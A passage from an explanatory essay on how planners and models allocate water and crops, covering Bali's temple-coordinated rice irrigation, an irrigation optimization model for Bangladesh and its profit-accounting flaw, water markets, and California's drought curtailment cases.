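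Staff use the ranking to choose whom to contact, not who gets food. But it relies on the drivers' view of each delivery. If a driver finds a pantry closed, the staff will probably hear about it the next day. If families at a pantry get food they can't cook, RescueLens will detect the problem only when a driver happens to find out and mentions it in a comment.

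## Water temples and the irrigation plan in Bali

The Pittsburgh project used learned models because nobody could vote on every donation. Rice farmers on the Indonesian island of Bali make fewer decisions, meeting only a few times a year to decide when to flood and plant their fields. In the 1970s and 1980s, the government and its foreign advisers promoted a different schedule, meant to produce more rice. The case is a historical precedent that did not involve AI, though an anthropologist and an ecologist later used a computer model to study why the plan had failed.

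### Sharing water and starving pests

A subak is an association of farmers whose fields share a water source. *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces* (Lansing, Thurner and colleagues, 2017) dates subaks to the 11th century. *Questionnaire data analysis using information geometry* reports that subaks range from fewer than 50 farmers to more than 600.

Subaks that depend on the same weir or spring coordinate through temples. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes two neighbouring systems on the Petanu river. One weir waters 100 hectares farmed by a single subak. A few kilometres downstream, another waters 350 hectares belonging to ten subaks, whose representatives meet once a year at a shared temple to choose a cropping pattern.

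The planting pattern has to balance sharing water against controlling pests. Fields need the most water at the start of a crop, when the dry soil has to soak, so the river often can't supply everyone at once. Staggered planting spreads the demand, but it also lets rats, insects and plant diseases move from harvested fields to growing ones. If all the fields in a large area lie fallow together, the pests starve. Lansing and Miller cite field data that put pest losses at about 1% with synchronized harvests and at 50% or more with continual cropping.

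The simplified model has two farmers, who each choose one of two planting dates. The upstream farmer takes water first. The losses in the table are invented, and a full harvest counts as 100.

| Planting dates | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same date | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| Different dates, moderate pests | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Different dates, severe pests | 60 | 60 | 120 |
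| Same date, water shortage shared equally | 85 | 85 | 170 |

The upstream farmer always prefers that both farmers plant on the same date. Where pests are severe, the downstream farmer does too, and they only need to agree on the date, which they can do at a temple meeting even if the temple has no power to punish. Where pests are moderate, the downstream farmer would rather plant on a different date and harvest 80, unless the upstream farmer gives up some water. If they plant together and share the shortage, both harvest 85, so pests give upstream farmers a selfish reason to share water.

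Without such a deal, worse pests could raise the total harvest. In Lansing and Miller's theory, when pests are moderate, the two farmers choose planting dates at random. Their total harvest averages 165, of which the downstream farmer gets 75. When pests are severe, the farmers agree on a date, so the total rises to 170 but the downstream farmer's harvest falls to 70.

Real farmers have similar worries. In a 1998 survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks, nearly all of those in the middle and downstream parts were more concerned about water than about pests, while upstream farmers were about equally divided.

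### More rice, more often

Indonesia imported nearly a million tons of rice a year during the 1950s. In 1967 the government launched a programme called BIMAS, or "massive guidance", which offered farmers fertilizers, pesticides and the fast-growing, high-yielding rice of the Green Revolution, an international effort to raise harvests with new crop varieties. BIMAS reached Bali in 1971. By 1977 farmers had planted the new rice on about 70% of the terraces in the south of the island, and officials were urging them to grow three crops a year where possible. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing gives this history in a chapter of *Canals and Communities* (Mabry, 1996). At about the same time, the Asian Development Bank began a major irrigation engineering project in Bali.

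The planners were in effect maximizing the rice grown per year. A fallow field added nothing to that total, and much of its benefit went to the neighbours.

The Bank knew about this benefit. In 1984 Lansing sent it an unsolicited report in which he argued that the temples' schedules let farmers share water and control pests. In an internal memorandum, the Bank's director of irrigation and rural development projects agreed that large fallow areas affected pests. But the director expected well-run pest control programmes to let farmers grow rice all year round, as in parts of Java, and added that "there is no development without affecting traditional systems or customs". So the Bank left the fallow out of the plan, thinking pesticides could replace it.

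Production increased at first, but by 1974 field officials were reporting "chaos in water scheduling" and "explosions of rice pests". Breeders supplied a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, an insect, but a virus soon overwhelmed it. The next variety resisted the virus but succumbed to a fungus. In 1985 the public works department in Tabanan, Bali's largest rice-growing district, blamed continuous planting where water was plentiful and uncoordinated planting where it was scarce. World Bank officials reported in 1988 that pesticides had "pervasively polluted the island's soil and water resources".

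Farmers went back to synchronized planting on their own, and harvests began to recover. They could do this because they still worked the fields and held ceremonies at the temples.

In a performance audit completed in 1992, the Asian Development Bank's own evaluators concluded that the plan's replacement of the traditional system with a "high technology and bureaucratic solution" had been counterproductive and was the major factor in the decline of yields and cropped area between 1982 and 1985. This is strong evidence because the Bank had little reason to side with a critic it had dismissed, although the evaluators could also have read Lansing's explanation in print by then.

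Some popular accounts exaggerate. Hinduism Today's *Bali’s Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989) said that yields dropped every time a modern method arrived, but they rose at first. *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article reprinted by the irrigation institute IWMI, seems to place the collapse in production in the mid-1970s. Pest outbreaks had begun by then, but the decline that the Bank's evaluators described came several years later. Lansing and Miller report pest losses of nearly 100%, but only in some areas.

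Lansing's accounts differ on how much choice farmers had. In the 1996 chapter, he wrote that officials "encouraged" them to plant as often as possible, but in the 2004 paper with Miller, he wrote that the government legally required two or three crops a year. The government overrode the farmers if it legally required the extra planting. If officials only encouraged it, many farmers may have wanted the extra crop, and part of the damage came from each of them pursuing a reasonable preference independently.

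### Seven scales of coordination

In 1987 Lansing began building a simulation with James Kremer, a systems ecologist. The version they published in 1993 covers 172 subaks on the Oos and Petanu rivers. It calculates river flow from rainfall, season and elevation, then works out how the rice grows and how pests multiply and spread. A user proposes a planting schedule, and the program estimates the harvests.

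Lansing's chapter in Mabry's book uses a three-field version with made-up values to explain the logic. When the share of runoff released to farms downstream rises from 25% to 30%, the first harvest in one field drops from 11 tonnes a hectare to about 7.4. Staggering the two groups' planting dates removes the shortage.

Lansing and Kremer used the full model to compare seven scales of coordination. At the largest scale, all 172 subaks planted together, which starved the pests but required too much water at once. At the smallest, each subak followed its own schedule, and pests eventually destroyed up to 100% of the crop. Harvests were highest at an intermediate scale, with subaks planting in the groups that the temples already coordinated. According to the article IWMI reprinted, this held for both traditional and Green Revolution rice.

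The researchers also compared the model's predictions with two actual harvests from 1989 and found a correlation of about 0.90. That is a good result, but it tests only part of the argument. Predictions that were all double the actual harvests could still correlate perfectly with them. The harvests also came from the schedules farmers were using that year, so they can't confirm the model's predictions for the other scales.

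Outsiders can at least examine the calculations. Janssen (2014) published *Lansing-Kremer model of the Balinese irrigation system*, a replication of one version of the model that anyone can run, and a philosopher at another university later helped fix some of its bugs.

### Copying the best neighbour

Lansing and Kremer also wanted to know how farmers could have found good schedules without a central planner. They started the simulated subaks on random schedules and gave them all one rule. At the end of each year, a subak compared its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours and, if any had done better, copied the schedule of the neighbour with the best harvest.

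In hundreds of runs with realistic settings, the subaks settled into a stable pattern within ten simulated years. Harvests rose and became nearly equal, and the pattern resembled the one the temples actually maintained. When the researchers made pests less harmful, coordination largely disappeared, as the two-farmer model predicts.

The World Food Programme's ration optimizer needs data on the whole operation in one place, but a subak needs to know only five harvests, including its own. Its farmers can see in their fields when a schedule works badly and change it next season. The modellers still chose the preference, since they set every simulated subak to maximize its rice harvest. Reanalysis of the original model has also shown that the subaks' ability to organize themselves depends on how pests behave and how farmers are assumed to make decisions.

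In the 2017 study, Lansing and colleagues applied the same idea to 10,000 imaginary farms on a square grid, each following one of four schedules. A farm's harvest is

harvest = 5 − *a* / (0.1 + *p*) − *b* × *w*

where *p* is the share of nearby farms on the same schedule and *w* is the share of all farms on it. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much harm pests and water shortages do. In one run *a* was 0.5 and *b* was 9.6.

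If the four schedules are equally common, water shortages reduce each farm's harvest by 2.4. When the schedules are scattered at random, only a quarter of a farm's neighbours share its schedule, and pests reduce the harvest by another 1.4, to about 1.2. If all its neighbours share its schedule, pests reduce the harvest by less than 0.5, leaving about 2.1. Farms can therefore harvest more by using the same schedule as their neighbours, as long as the whole grid doesn't choose the same one. In the simulation, blocks of farms with the same schedule formed within ten rounds, or five years at two crops a year, and average harvests came close to their maximum.

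Copying what most neighbours did worked about as well as copying the most successful neighbour. Good harvests therefore don't prove that farmers were comparing results, since conformity could also have produced them.

The researchers compared the simulated blocks with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. In both, small blocks were common and large ones rare, in similar proportions. In the district of Gianyar, doubling the minimum block size roughly halved the number of blocks that met it. But the match requires *b* to be about 20 times *a*, a ratio the researchers found by comparing the results with the images. They also acknowledge that such patterns can have many causes. Milikich (2023), in *Utilizing Remote Sensing to Analyze Land Usage and Rice Planting Patterns*, calls the evidence not entirely conclusive and proposes using radar as well as optical images to follow the crop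 cycle.

The grid contains no temples, and neighbours in it could still reach a good pattern, so it can't show that the temples were necessary. Lansing and colleagues think the temples and their ritual calendar made the adjustment easier.

### Lords, landowners and other causes of pests

*Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, Galesic's introduction to a reprint of the 1993 paper, calls Bali a wonderful example of bottom-up organization. Other scholars question how bottom-up it was. In *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper*, Hauser-Schäublin (2012) argues that lords and dynasties helped manage irrigation and competed for supremacy in the major temple. She rejects the idea that subaks kept the same democratic form for 900 years, and accuses Lansing of selecting and interpreting sources to fit his theory. Lansing replies that Bali's kingdoms were small and unstable, and that their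 rulers taxed rice land but left the water to farmers.

Large harvests don't show whose preferences the irrigation schedules served, because a lord who collected part of the crop would also have wanted them. Colonial records describe farmers on royal land who owed an extra rice tax and had to work on the king's buildings. The simulations measure the rice in the field, before anyone takes a share.

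The models also leave out most conflict within a subak. The 1993 model treats each subak as one farmer. Lansing and Miller justify this by pointing to family ties, long acquaintance and formal penalties for breaking the rules. They found that harvests on test plots were usually within 5% of one another, and 39 of 40 farmers surveyed thought their harvest was about the same as their neighbours'. But even with equal yields per hectare, a farmer with twice the land gets twice as much rice. *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection* defines subaks as associations of people who own irrigated land, so where membership follows ownership, landless labourers have no say in the schedule.

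Accounts differ on who sets the irrigation plan. SESYNC, an American environmental research centre, describes priests setting irrigation schedules after consulting farmers. Lansing and colleagues describe farmers deciding by consensus and elected leaders negotiating between subaks.

In another objection, Hauser-Schäublin cites the anthropologist Andrew Vayda, who pointed out that the two main insect pests of the Green Revolution years had been much less of a threat before. The new rice was often more vulnerable, and pesticides also killed the insects that ate the pests, as Lansing accepts. Because the rice and pesticide use changed along with the planting schedules, the events of the 1970s and 1980s can't show how much of the damage came from losing the common fallow. Lansing's surveys in the 1990s are better evidence, since they found fewer pests in subaks that synchronized their fallows.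 Research in Java suggests that synchronized fallowing works well over 10 to 100 hectares but poorly over thousands, perhaps because the pests' natural enemies take too long to return.

### What the meetings could take into account

Lansing and Miller also studied videotapes of monthly meetings between the heads of 14 subaks. The subaks synchronized more of their planting in years with many pests and staggered it more in years with little rain. The leaders brought recent information about their fields and could say how much water their members would give up in return for fewer pests. The Bank's planners had neither kind of information when they assumed that pesticides would be enough.

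Lansing and Kremer's computer model included the benefit of a shared fallow, and present-day crop planning models could too. But somebody first had to recognize that the temples were more than a "rice cult", as officials had called them. By 1994 Lansing was introducing a prototype for farmers and agricultural advisers, meant to fit new rice varieties into the temple system. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization provided funding, and two Apple programmers helped.

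Coordination between neighbours also depends on local conditions. In Bali, groundwater refills a river within a kilometre or two of a weir that has taken most of its flow, so small groups of subaks can settle their schedules face to face. On a desert river, taking water upstream may affect farms far downstream, and upstream farmers don't face the risk of pests spreading from those farms that would give them a reason to cooperate. Even in Bali, subaks have had little success against the spread of tourism and unregulated building, according to the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), which estimates that about a thousand hectares of rice paddies are lost each year.

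## Models that choose which crops to plant and how much to irrigate

Bali's irrigation planners counted the rice harvest but not the benefits of leaving fields fallow. Newer crop-planning models often have a second objective, such as the flow left in a river. *A Multiobjective Optimization Framework for Irrigation Water Allocation* (Sultana, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for the Muhuri Irrigation Project in south-eastern Bangladesh, where a dam supplies river water in the dry season and keeps salt water from the Bay of Bengal out of the fields. The model uses nonlinear programming, which works like linear programming but also allows curved relationships between quantities. It involves no machine learning.

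### Crops and river flow at Muhuri

The program sets the number of hectares for each of ten crops and the amount of water released down the river in each of twelve months. It measures water in gigalitres (GL), or billions of litres.

One objective is profit, which is crop sales minus the costs of growing the crops and supplying the water. River water costs 26,000 Australian dollars per gigalitre to deliver, and groundwater costs 100,000 to pump. The researchers kept Australian dollars so that they could compare their results with earlier work.

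The other objective is to minimize the river's shortfall, which is the total amount by which monthly releases fall below a target of 100 GL. Releasing extra water in July does not make up for releasing too little in January.

The model calculates how much water the crops need from evapotranspiration, the water that leaves a field as vapour from soil and plants. It multiplies a reference value by a crop coefficient, which depends on the crop and its stage of growth, and subtracts rainfall. For example, if the reference value is 150 millimetres in a month, the coefficient is 1.1 and 15 millimetres of rain falls, the crop needs another 150 millimetres. Over 1,000 hectares, that is 1.5 GL.

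The constraints limit the total area to 23,076 hectares and pumping to 50 GL a year. Each crop must cover between 1,000 and 5,000 hectares. The researchers report three main results, all for a dry year.

| Plan | Crops | Monthly release | Yearly shortfall | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 5,000 ha each of sugar cane, winter vegetables and summer vegetables, 2,076 ha of potatoes, 1,000 ha of each other crop | 0 | 1,200 GL | AUD 1.497 billion |
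| Profit, with the river target as a constraint | The same | 100 GL | 0 | AUD 1.408 billion |
| River first | 1,000 ha of each crop, the rest unplanted | 200 GL | 0 | AUD 0.274 billion |

In the first two plans, nine of the ten crops are at their upper or lower limit, and potatoes get the remaining land. If the upper limit were 6,000 hectares, two of the three favoured crops would probably expand to 6,000, the third would shrink to 4,076, and potatoes would drop to the minimum. Whoever chose the limits therefore decided much of the cropping plan. Sultana and colleagues say that the upper limit keeps the mix of crops realistic, and that these results show the extremes of what is possible and are not meant as plans for farmers to follow.

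### The trade-off curve

To find plans between the extremes, the researchers give profit and river flow weights that add up to 1. The program optimizes one weighted goal while using the other as a limit, then swaps them and discards either answer if it is worse than the other. Repeating this for 500 pairs of weights took about ten seconds on a laptop and produced 989 plans. Ullah and Nehring's earlier study of the same project took almost twelve hours to find 34 plans, none with a shortfall above 35 GL.

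Planners can look at the finished curve and pick a point, so nobody has to decide in advance how much the river matters. But they can choose only from the plans the solver finds. When the researchers tried a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate plans by combining and altering them, it found no plan with a shortfall above about 130 GL.

Meeting the river target in full reduces profit by 6%, from AUD 1.497 billion under the first plan in the paper's table to AUD 1.408 billion under the second. The paper describes the trade-off as continuing down to about AUD 0.2 billion, but it ends at the second plan, which earns five times as much as the third, so the third isn't Pareto-efficient. Someone who compared only the first and last plans would think that protecting the river costs more than 80% of the profit.

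A compromise halfway along the real curve would have a shortfall of 600 GL and, by the model's formula, a profit of AUD 1.452 billion. The crops would be the same as at either end. The river might get 50 GL every month, or 100 GL a month for six months and nothing for the other six. The model scores these equally, although fish are much more likely to survive if the river gets water every month.

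### Paid for water that no crop needed

Even the 6% is doubtful, because the model calculates pumping as the water the crops need minus the river water sent to the fields. If the fields get more river water than the crops need, the result is negative, and the profit formula counts negative pumping as income.

Suppose the crops need 20 GL in a month and the river carries 120 GL. If the program leaves 100 GL in the river, the crops get their 20 GL without pumping. If it sends all 120 GL to the fields, the calculated pumping is −100 GL. The formula then subtracts AUD 2.6 million for delivering the extra river water and adds AUD 10 million for the negative pumping, so profit rises by AUD 7.4 million even though the crops use no more water.

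Over twelve months, that would come to AUD 88.8 million, exactly the difference in profit between the first two plans. The 1,200 GL that the first plan takes from the river's target would cover all the project's farmland to a depth of more than five metres. Most of the apparent cost of protecting the river is therefore a credit for water that no crop could have used. The true cost could be much lower, depending on how much extra pumping the dry months would require.

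Two of the researchers had already described this fault in an older model. In *A Multiobjective Water Allocation Model for Economic Efficiency and Environmental Sustainability* (January 2026), Sultana, Rizvi and Wadhawan warned that negative pumping could inflate profits, and they corrected the fault in a new model for the Rajshahi area in north-western Bangladesh. The Muhuri paper, revised that May, still has the uncorrected formula. Its constraints also allow the program to release more water in a month than the river carries.

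The profit figures look wrong too. AUD 1.497 billion is almost AUD 65,000 a hectare, far more than these crops normally earn in Bangladesh, so there may be an error in the prices or the currency conversion. Sultana and colleagues took all their data unchanged from earlier publications, so they would have carried over any mistake. But they published their formulas and water costs, so an outsider can find the negative pumping with a calculator, which nobody could do with Telangana's ration card software.

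### What farmers might want from the plan

The Muhuri model treats the whole project as one farm. Sultana and colleagues note that farmers at the ends of the canals often get less than their share of water, but the model has no variable for who gets it. The model also leaves out farmers' tastes, debts and food supplies. The researchers acknowledge that it omits social and institutional factors and uncertainty about harvests and the weather.

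The planners could add some of these as constraints. The profit-only plan allocates a total of just 3,000 hectares to three types of rice, 13% of the land. A family that now eats its own rice would have to sell vegetables and buy rice, and would go hungry if vegetable prices fell. The planners could ask households how much rice they want to grow for themselves, and reserve enough land for it before maximizing profit on the rest.

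A model that maximizes average profit can choose crops that leave a farmer unable to repay debt. In a hypothetical example, a hectare of rice earns $1,000 every year, while a hectare of vegetables earns $2,600 in a good year and loses $200 in a bad one. If good and bad years are equally likely, vegetables average $1,200, so the model chooses them. But a farmer with one hectare who must repay $500 a year would default in every bad year. If the model had to ensure that the farmer could make the payment even in bad years, it could allocate at most about 42% of the land to vegetables and the rest to rice. Average profit would then be $1,083 a year, $117 less than from vegetables alone.

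A model could represent farmers' reluctance to change crops as a cost for each hectare switched, or as a limit on how much of a farm can switch in one year. Modelers can't get either number from published average yields and prices, so someone would have to ask farmers. Tenants and landowners would have to be asked separately, since a tenant may pay for a failed crop that the landowner recommended.

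The Rajshahi model leaves out some of farmers' choices in another way. From May to October, farmers there typically grow quick crops such as vegetables, mung beans and sesame. The researchers omit these crops because farmers plant them on flexible schedules and change them often, which makes them hard to model. That flexibility may be why farmers grow them.

The same model improves on Muhuri's fixed river target by tying the target to the season. From November to April, the target is the river's entire flow. From May, irrigation can take up to 60% of the water. But six of the nine crops in the model grow mainly in the dry months. If planners met the target in full, farmers would have to irrigate those crops from wells, in an area where groundwater is already declining.

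### Rearranging crops across whole countries

Other researchers have modeled what would happen if farmers across a whole country, or the whole world, grew different crops. In a 2017 global study, *Increased food production and reduced water use through optimized crop distribution*, Kyle Davis and three colleagues rearranged 14 major crops on existing rain-fed and irrigated farmland to reduce water consumption. The new arrangement could feed another 825 million people while using 14% less rainwater and 12% less irrigation water.

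Davis also led a 2018 study of India, *Alternative cereals can improve water use and nutrient supply in India*. It modelled replacing rice in each district with whichever of maize, sorghum, finger millet and pearl millet needed the least irrigation water. Demand for irrigation water fell by 33%, and the cereals supplied 27% more iron, 13% more zinc and slightly fewer calories.

These estimates assume that farmers switch crops and don't predict how many would, so the 33% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. An Indian farmer who can sell rice to the government at a guaranteed price takes a risk by planting millet, and a family used to rice may not want to eat millet.

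Wei Xie and colleagues took more account of farmers' interests in *Crop switching can enhance environmental sustainability and farmer incomes in China*, published in *Nature* in 2023. Optimizing one goal at a time, as a single ministry might, could worsen results for other goals or regions. When they ruled out such losses, farmers' incomes rose by 2.9–7.5%, irrigation water use fell by 4.5–18.5%, and fertilizer and pesticide use also fell. The higher incomes give farmers a reason to take part, but some could still be worse off even if average income rises. The plan also depends on central coordination, and the Balinese case shows how much planners can miss when they set schedules from far away.

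### Matching farmers who buy and sell water

A water market leaves the choice of crop to the farmer. In *Value-based Resource Matching with Fairness Criteria*, Adiga, Marathe and colleagues (2024) propose a program to match buyers and sellers of water during a drought in the western United States. Under prior appropriation, the rule that serves older water rights first, officials cut off everyone whose right is newer than a certain date. Farmers who still have water become potential sellers, and those cut off become potential buyers.

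The program assigns a value to each unit of water for each farmer. It allows a sale if the buyer values the unit at least as much as the seller and geography and water law permit the transfer. It then searches for the set of sales that adds the most value.

Suppose a seller has two units of water, each worth $50 on a hay field. A fruit grower and a grain farmer each need two units. The first unit is worth $300 to the fruit grower and the second $200. For the grain farmer, the values are $120 and $60. Selling both units to the fruit grower adds $400 in value, the largest possible gain. If the rules guarantee each buyer at least one unit, the gain falls by $80 to $320.

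Adiga and colleagues also offer a stricter fairness rule for markets with one seller. It measures the share of each buyer's needs that the sale meets, and raises the lowest share as far as possible, then the next lowest. In the example, each buyer would get one unit, or half of what they need. This version treats all units as equally valuable, so the fruit grower's higher profit no longer affects the allocation.

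The program always meets a minimum guaranteed to a single farmer if it can find a solution. It meets a minimum guaranteed to a group, such as all the small farms on a stream, only on average over its random choices, so the group could get less in a particular drought.

The researchers tested the method on 93 water rights in the Touchet valley and 77 in the Yakima valley, in Washington State. They set the value of the water themselves, using each crop's revenue and water needs, and assumed that everyone reports honestly and takes part in the market. They acknowledge that some farmers would rather farm than sell their water, even at a loss, and that someone who might lose an orchard could pay far more than one year's crop is worth. If the program values an orchard's water at $300 when losing the trees would cost $3,000, it may sell the water to a vegetable grower for $400.

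The model also assumes that somebody uses every unit of water, sold or not. The river isn't a buyer, and farm workers have no say in whether their employer sells. The sale price is determined separately, so the program can calculate a large gain without showing how buyer and seller divide it.

Reducing the flow from some wells is another alternative, besides trading, to cutting off newer rights completely. *Multi-objective optimization of a hydro-economic model in an over-allocated agricultural basin* (2026) tests ways of reducing groundwater pumping in the western United States. Partial reductions gave much better results than shutting wells down entirely by seniority. The study is a proof of concept, and holders of older rights might object to any plan that no longer puts them first.

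### Farms and semiconductor plants

Farmers also compete for water with other industries. Virginia Tech's *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026) describes a causal AI model, which is designed to identify causes and effects instead of only patterns. It could estimate, for example, how a new chip plant in Arizona would affect irrigation in neighbouring states. The model uses data on farming, rivers, climate and industry to produce "optimized recommendations" for each of the 50 US states.

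The university's announcement doesn't say how the model weights crops, chips and rivers, or who chose the weights, but it does suggest some priorities. The model is designed to find ways to reduce water stress "without sacrificing economic growth", which makes growth sound more like a constraint than a goal to weigh against others. Feras Batarseh, who leads the project, says that if farms used 10 or 20% less water, there would be room for industries such as chip manufacturing.

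If a state's farms withdraw 1,000 gigalitres (GL) of water a year, a 10% saving would free 100 GL. The state could give that water to a chip plant, leave it in a river or aquifer, or let other farmers use it. Greater efficiency doesn't determine which of these uses is best. The real saving may be less than 100 GL, because some of the water that a field "wastes" seeps into the ground and supplies somebody else's well.

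Batarseh says the goal is to support both farms and factories rather than choose between them. That may be possible in many places, but a severe drought can force a choice. More than 40% of the chip plants announced since 2021 will be in river basins likely to face high or extremely high water stress under future climate scenarios, according to The Conversation's *Climate change puts global semiconductor manufacturing at risk*.

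*Not All Water Consumption Is Equal* (2025) shows how much a weight can change the result when comparing the American plants of the chip maker Intel. A site in Oregon consumes the most water, 18.2 billion litres a year, but weighting each litre by local water scarcity gives the Arizona plants a much greater impact. The study also discounts the future by 3% a year, so water stress thirty years from now counts for about 41% as much as the same stress today. Someone who expects to be farming in Arizona in thirty years might choose a lower discount rate.

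In Virginia Tech's *AI can predict and plan ahead for drought* (2026), Batarseh describes AI agents that learn irrigation schedules and crop allocations by trial and error in simulations. Such an agent needs a score for each outcome. If the score counts both a lost tonne of maize and a lost day of chip production in dollars, the agent will usually favor chip production, so somebody has to decide whether dollars are the right measure.

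### Irrigation advice on real farms

Water savings of 10 or 20% are realistic under good conditions. *Precision farming cuts water use while raising crop yields, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a two-year trial in Puglia, southern Italy, in which sensor-guided irrigation used about 15% less water on tomatoes than farmers' usual methods and produced larger harvests. On table grapes it saved 8–15%. *Where artificial intelligence meets water stewardship in agriculture* (Tri-State Livestock News, 2026) describes a study on Nebraska farms in which a commercial scheduling tool used 29–43% less water on maize and 10–37% less on soybeans than growers' own practice, with similar yields.

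Farmers who buy or receive the same kinds of equipment outside a trial may not get the same results. For *Exploring technology adoption and integration into irrigation decisions amongst farmers*, Egbebiyi (2026) visited 45 farms in dry parts of Jordan and interviewed the farmers. They adopted the technology mainly to save water. Some became interested during COVID-19 curfews, and some were refugees struggling to farm in an unfamiliar climate. Grants paid for 69% of the technology. Weather stations were the most common device, found on 51% of farms, mainly those with grants. Farmers who spent their own money preferred soil moisture sensors and systems that control irrigation.

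Only two of the 45 farms (4.4%) had identified the soil and crop parameters needed for scientific irrigation scheduling. One of these is the crop coefficient, which the Muhuri model also uses. If a weather station gives a reference evapotranspiration of 6 millimetres a day, young tomato plants with a coefficient of 0.6 need 3.6 millimetres, but later in the season, when the coefficient is about 1.15, they need 6.9 millimetres. A farmer who supplied 6 millimetres a day throughout would give the young plants two-thirds more water than they need and the mature plants 13% less.

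Another missing number was field capacity, the amount of water a soil can hold after the excess has drained away. If the soil around the roots has room for 20 millimetres and the farmer applies 30, the other 10 drains below the roots. A weather station can't measure field capacity, because it depends on the soil.

The other 43 farms relied on rules of thumb and trial and error, irrigating a little more when it was hot and a little less when it was cool. They could have made much the same decisions using temperature readings. Their approach isn't necessarily bad farming, since experienced growers can learn a lot from their plants.

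A farmer who distrusts irrigation advice can ignore it, unlike a family whose ration card a computer has cancelled, but getting the advice corrected is harder. Jordan's national soil and agricultural services did not help farmers find the missing parameters, so farmers mostly had to solve equipment problems themselves. Egbebiyi found that they persisted, and recommends modest changes to grants, installation and farm advisory services. A grant that paid for a soil test and an agronomist's visit as well as the weather station could have given many more of these farms the parameters they lacked.

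## Water cut-offs and groundwater limits in California

California farmers who ignore a water cut-off risk a fine, unlike farmers in Jordan who ignore a weather station. In a drought, the state's water rights regulator, the State Water Resources Control Board, works out which rights the rivers can't supply and tells the holders to stop taking water, which officials call curtailment. The calculation is mostly addition and subtraction in a spreadsheet, using river forecasts. It needs no optimizer or machine learning because the law already sets the order in which people get water.

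### Who has to stop first

California has two main kinds of right to river water. A riparian right belongs to land that touches a stream, and in a shortage all riparian users cut back in proportion. An appropriative right lets someone use water away from the stream or store it for another season. Appropriative rights follow the rule of prior appropriation, which gives water to holders of the oldest rights first. Rights that began before 19 December 1914, when the state's permit system took effect, need no permit. People could acquire them by diverting and using water.

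Stored water belongs to whoever stored it, so a farmer may see plenty of water flowing past the pump and have no right to any of it.

The Board's staff decide who must stop taking water by estimating the natural flow and subtracting each user's demand, starting with the most senior. When nothing is left, everyone further down the list has to stop.

| Farm | Right dates from | Actual use | Reported use | Left over, using actual figures | Left over, using reported figures |
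|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1890 | 40 | 70 | 60 | 30 |
| B | 1910 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 1925 | 30 | 30 | 0 | C must stop |

There is enough water for all three farms. But A has reported 70 units, perhaps by entering some of the same water under two different rights, so the calculation leaves nothing for C. C's crop dries out while 30 units flow past its pump. Overstating the supply would have caused a different problem, by promising C water that didn't exist.

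A loses nothing by its mistake, so it has little reason to check for errors. It may even prefer to report too much, because a holder who stops using part of a right can forfeit that part.

### The Byron-Bethany and West Side cases

In June 2015, in the fourth year of a severe drought, the Board told holders of rights dating from 1903 or later in the Sacramento and San Joaquin river basins to stop diverting water. The two rivers meet in the Delta, east of San Francisco. One of these rights holders was the Byron-Bethany Irrigation District, which claims a right from May 1914, seven months before the permit system began. The district supplied about 160 growers and 15,000 residents, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district* (2016).

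The Board's enforcement staff accused Byron-Bethany of taking water without a right from 13 to 25 June, and proposed a $1,553,250 fine. They also sought an order against the nearby West Side Irrigation District, whose right dates from 1916. Inspectors had found two of its pumps taking about 8 cubic feet (230 litres) of water a second.

At a hearing in March 2016, the staff had to prove that no water was available to these two districts on the dates in question. The draft order in the State Water Resources Control Board's *Consideration of a Proposed Order Dismissing the Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2016) describes three problems with the staff's evidence.

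The staff relied on forecast graphs, although by then they had measured flows and water users' reports for that summer. They never submitted a complete analysis using the newer data. One revised graph updated the supply but not the demand, and another covered only the Sacramento basin. Both graphs left out an allowance for small tributaries and water returning from fields, which had added 2,252 cubic feet a second to the supply in the June forecast. Nobody explained the omission.

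The analysis also included demand that the tributaries could not meet. If a tributary carries 20 units of water and the farms along it claim 50, they can take at most 20. Counting all 50 against the whole river system's supply subtracts 30 units that those farms could not have taken, which makes water look scarcer for everyone else.

The remaining problem was an entry of 1,500 cubic feet a second for the San Joaquin River Exchange Contractors, a group of water users who normally receive imported or stored water. They had reported their use as a demand on the San Joaquin's natural flow, an unusual claim that the staff had not confirmed. The entry was almost 190 times the amount West Side was pumping.

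The staff's witnesses agreed that some corrections were needed but could not explain many of the choices behind the analysis. According to the draft order, the fundamental concern was that they had built the dataset but "were not the architects of its design". Even a better spreadsheet would have needed someone who could defend it under questioning.

The State Water Resources Control Board dismissed both cases on 7 June 2016 in *Order WR 2016-0015* (2016). In *Order Dismissing Pending Water Right Enforcement Actions Against Two Irrigation Districts*, it explained that the evidence was insufficient, although demand in 2015 had far exceeded supply. The Board did not find that the districts had been entitled to the water, and they may well have taken water that belonged to someone else. Boxall (2016) reported in *State water board drops record $1.5-million drought fine* that the Board planned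 a workshop on improving its calculations.

The Board separates the staff who bring a case from the members who hear it, and here the members ruled against the staff. This separation is a much stronger check than any of the food programmes offered recipients. But the districts had lawyers, and several water agencies and the city of San Francisco joined the proceedings. A single farm that received the same notice would have found it much harder to discover the 1,500 cubic feet.

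### What the courts allowed

The districts and other water agencies also sued over the notices. In July 2015 a Sacramento court found that the Board could not order them to stop diverting without first holding a hearing. The Board withdrew the order to stop but continued to warn that taking unavailable water could lead to penalties. A second trial court later agreed that the notices had violated due process, and the Board did not appeal that finding.

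The State Water Resources Control Board appealed a ruling that it had exceeded its powers, and lost. In *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022), the California Court of Appeal held that the law on unauthorized diversions did not let the Board cut off a whole class of valid pre-1914 rights just because it expected a shortage. The Board could still act against someone whose right was invalid or who took more than the right allowed. The Board responded that the court had taken "a narrow view" of its powers, according to Ag Alert's *Irrigators with senior water rights prevail in court fight* (2022).

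The ruling had less effect than it might have because the Board could still curtail rights through emergency regulations. State law lets it adopt these for a year at a time when water runs short, and renew them while the emergency lasts. The judges noted that the 2015 cut-offs might have been lawful if the Board had used this power. By the time of the ruling, the Board had been using it for a year.

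### The Delta method

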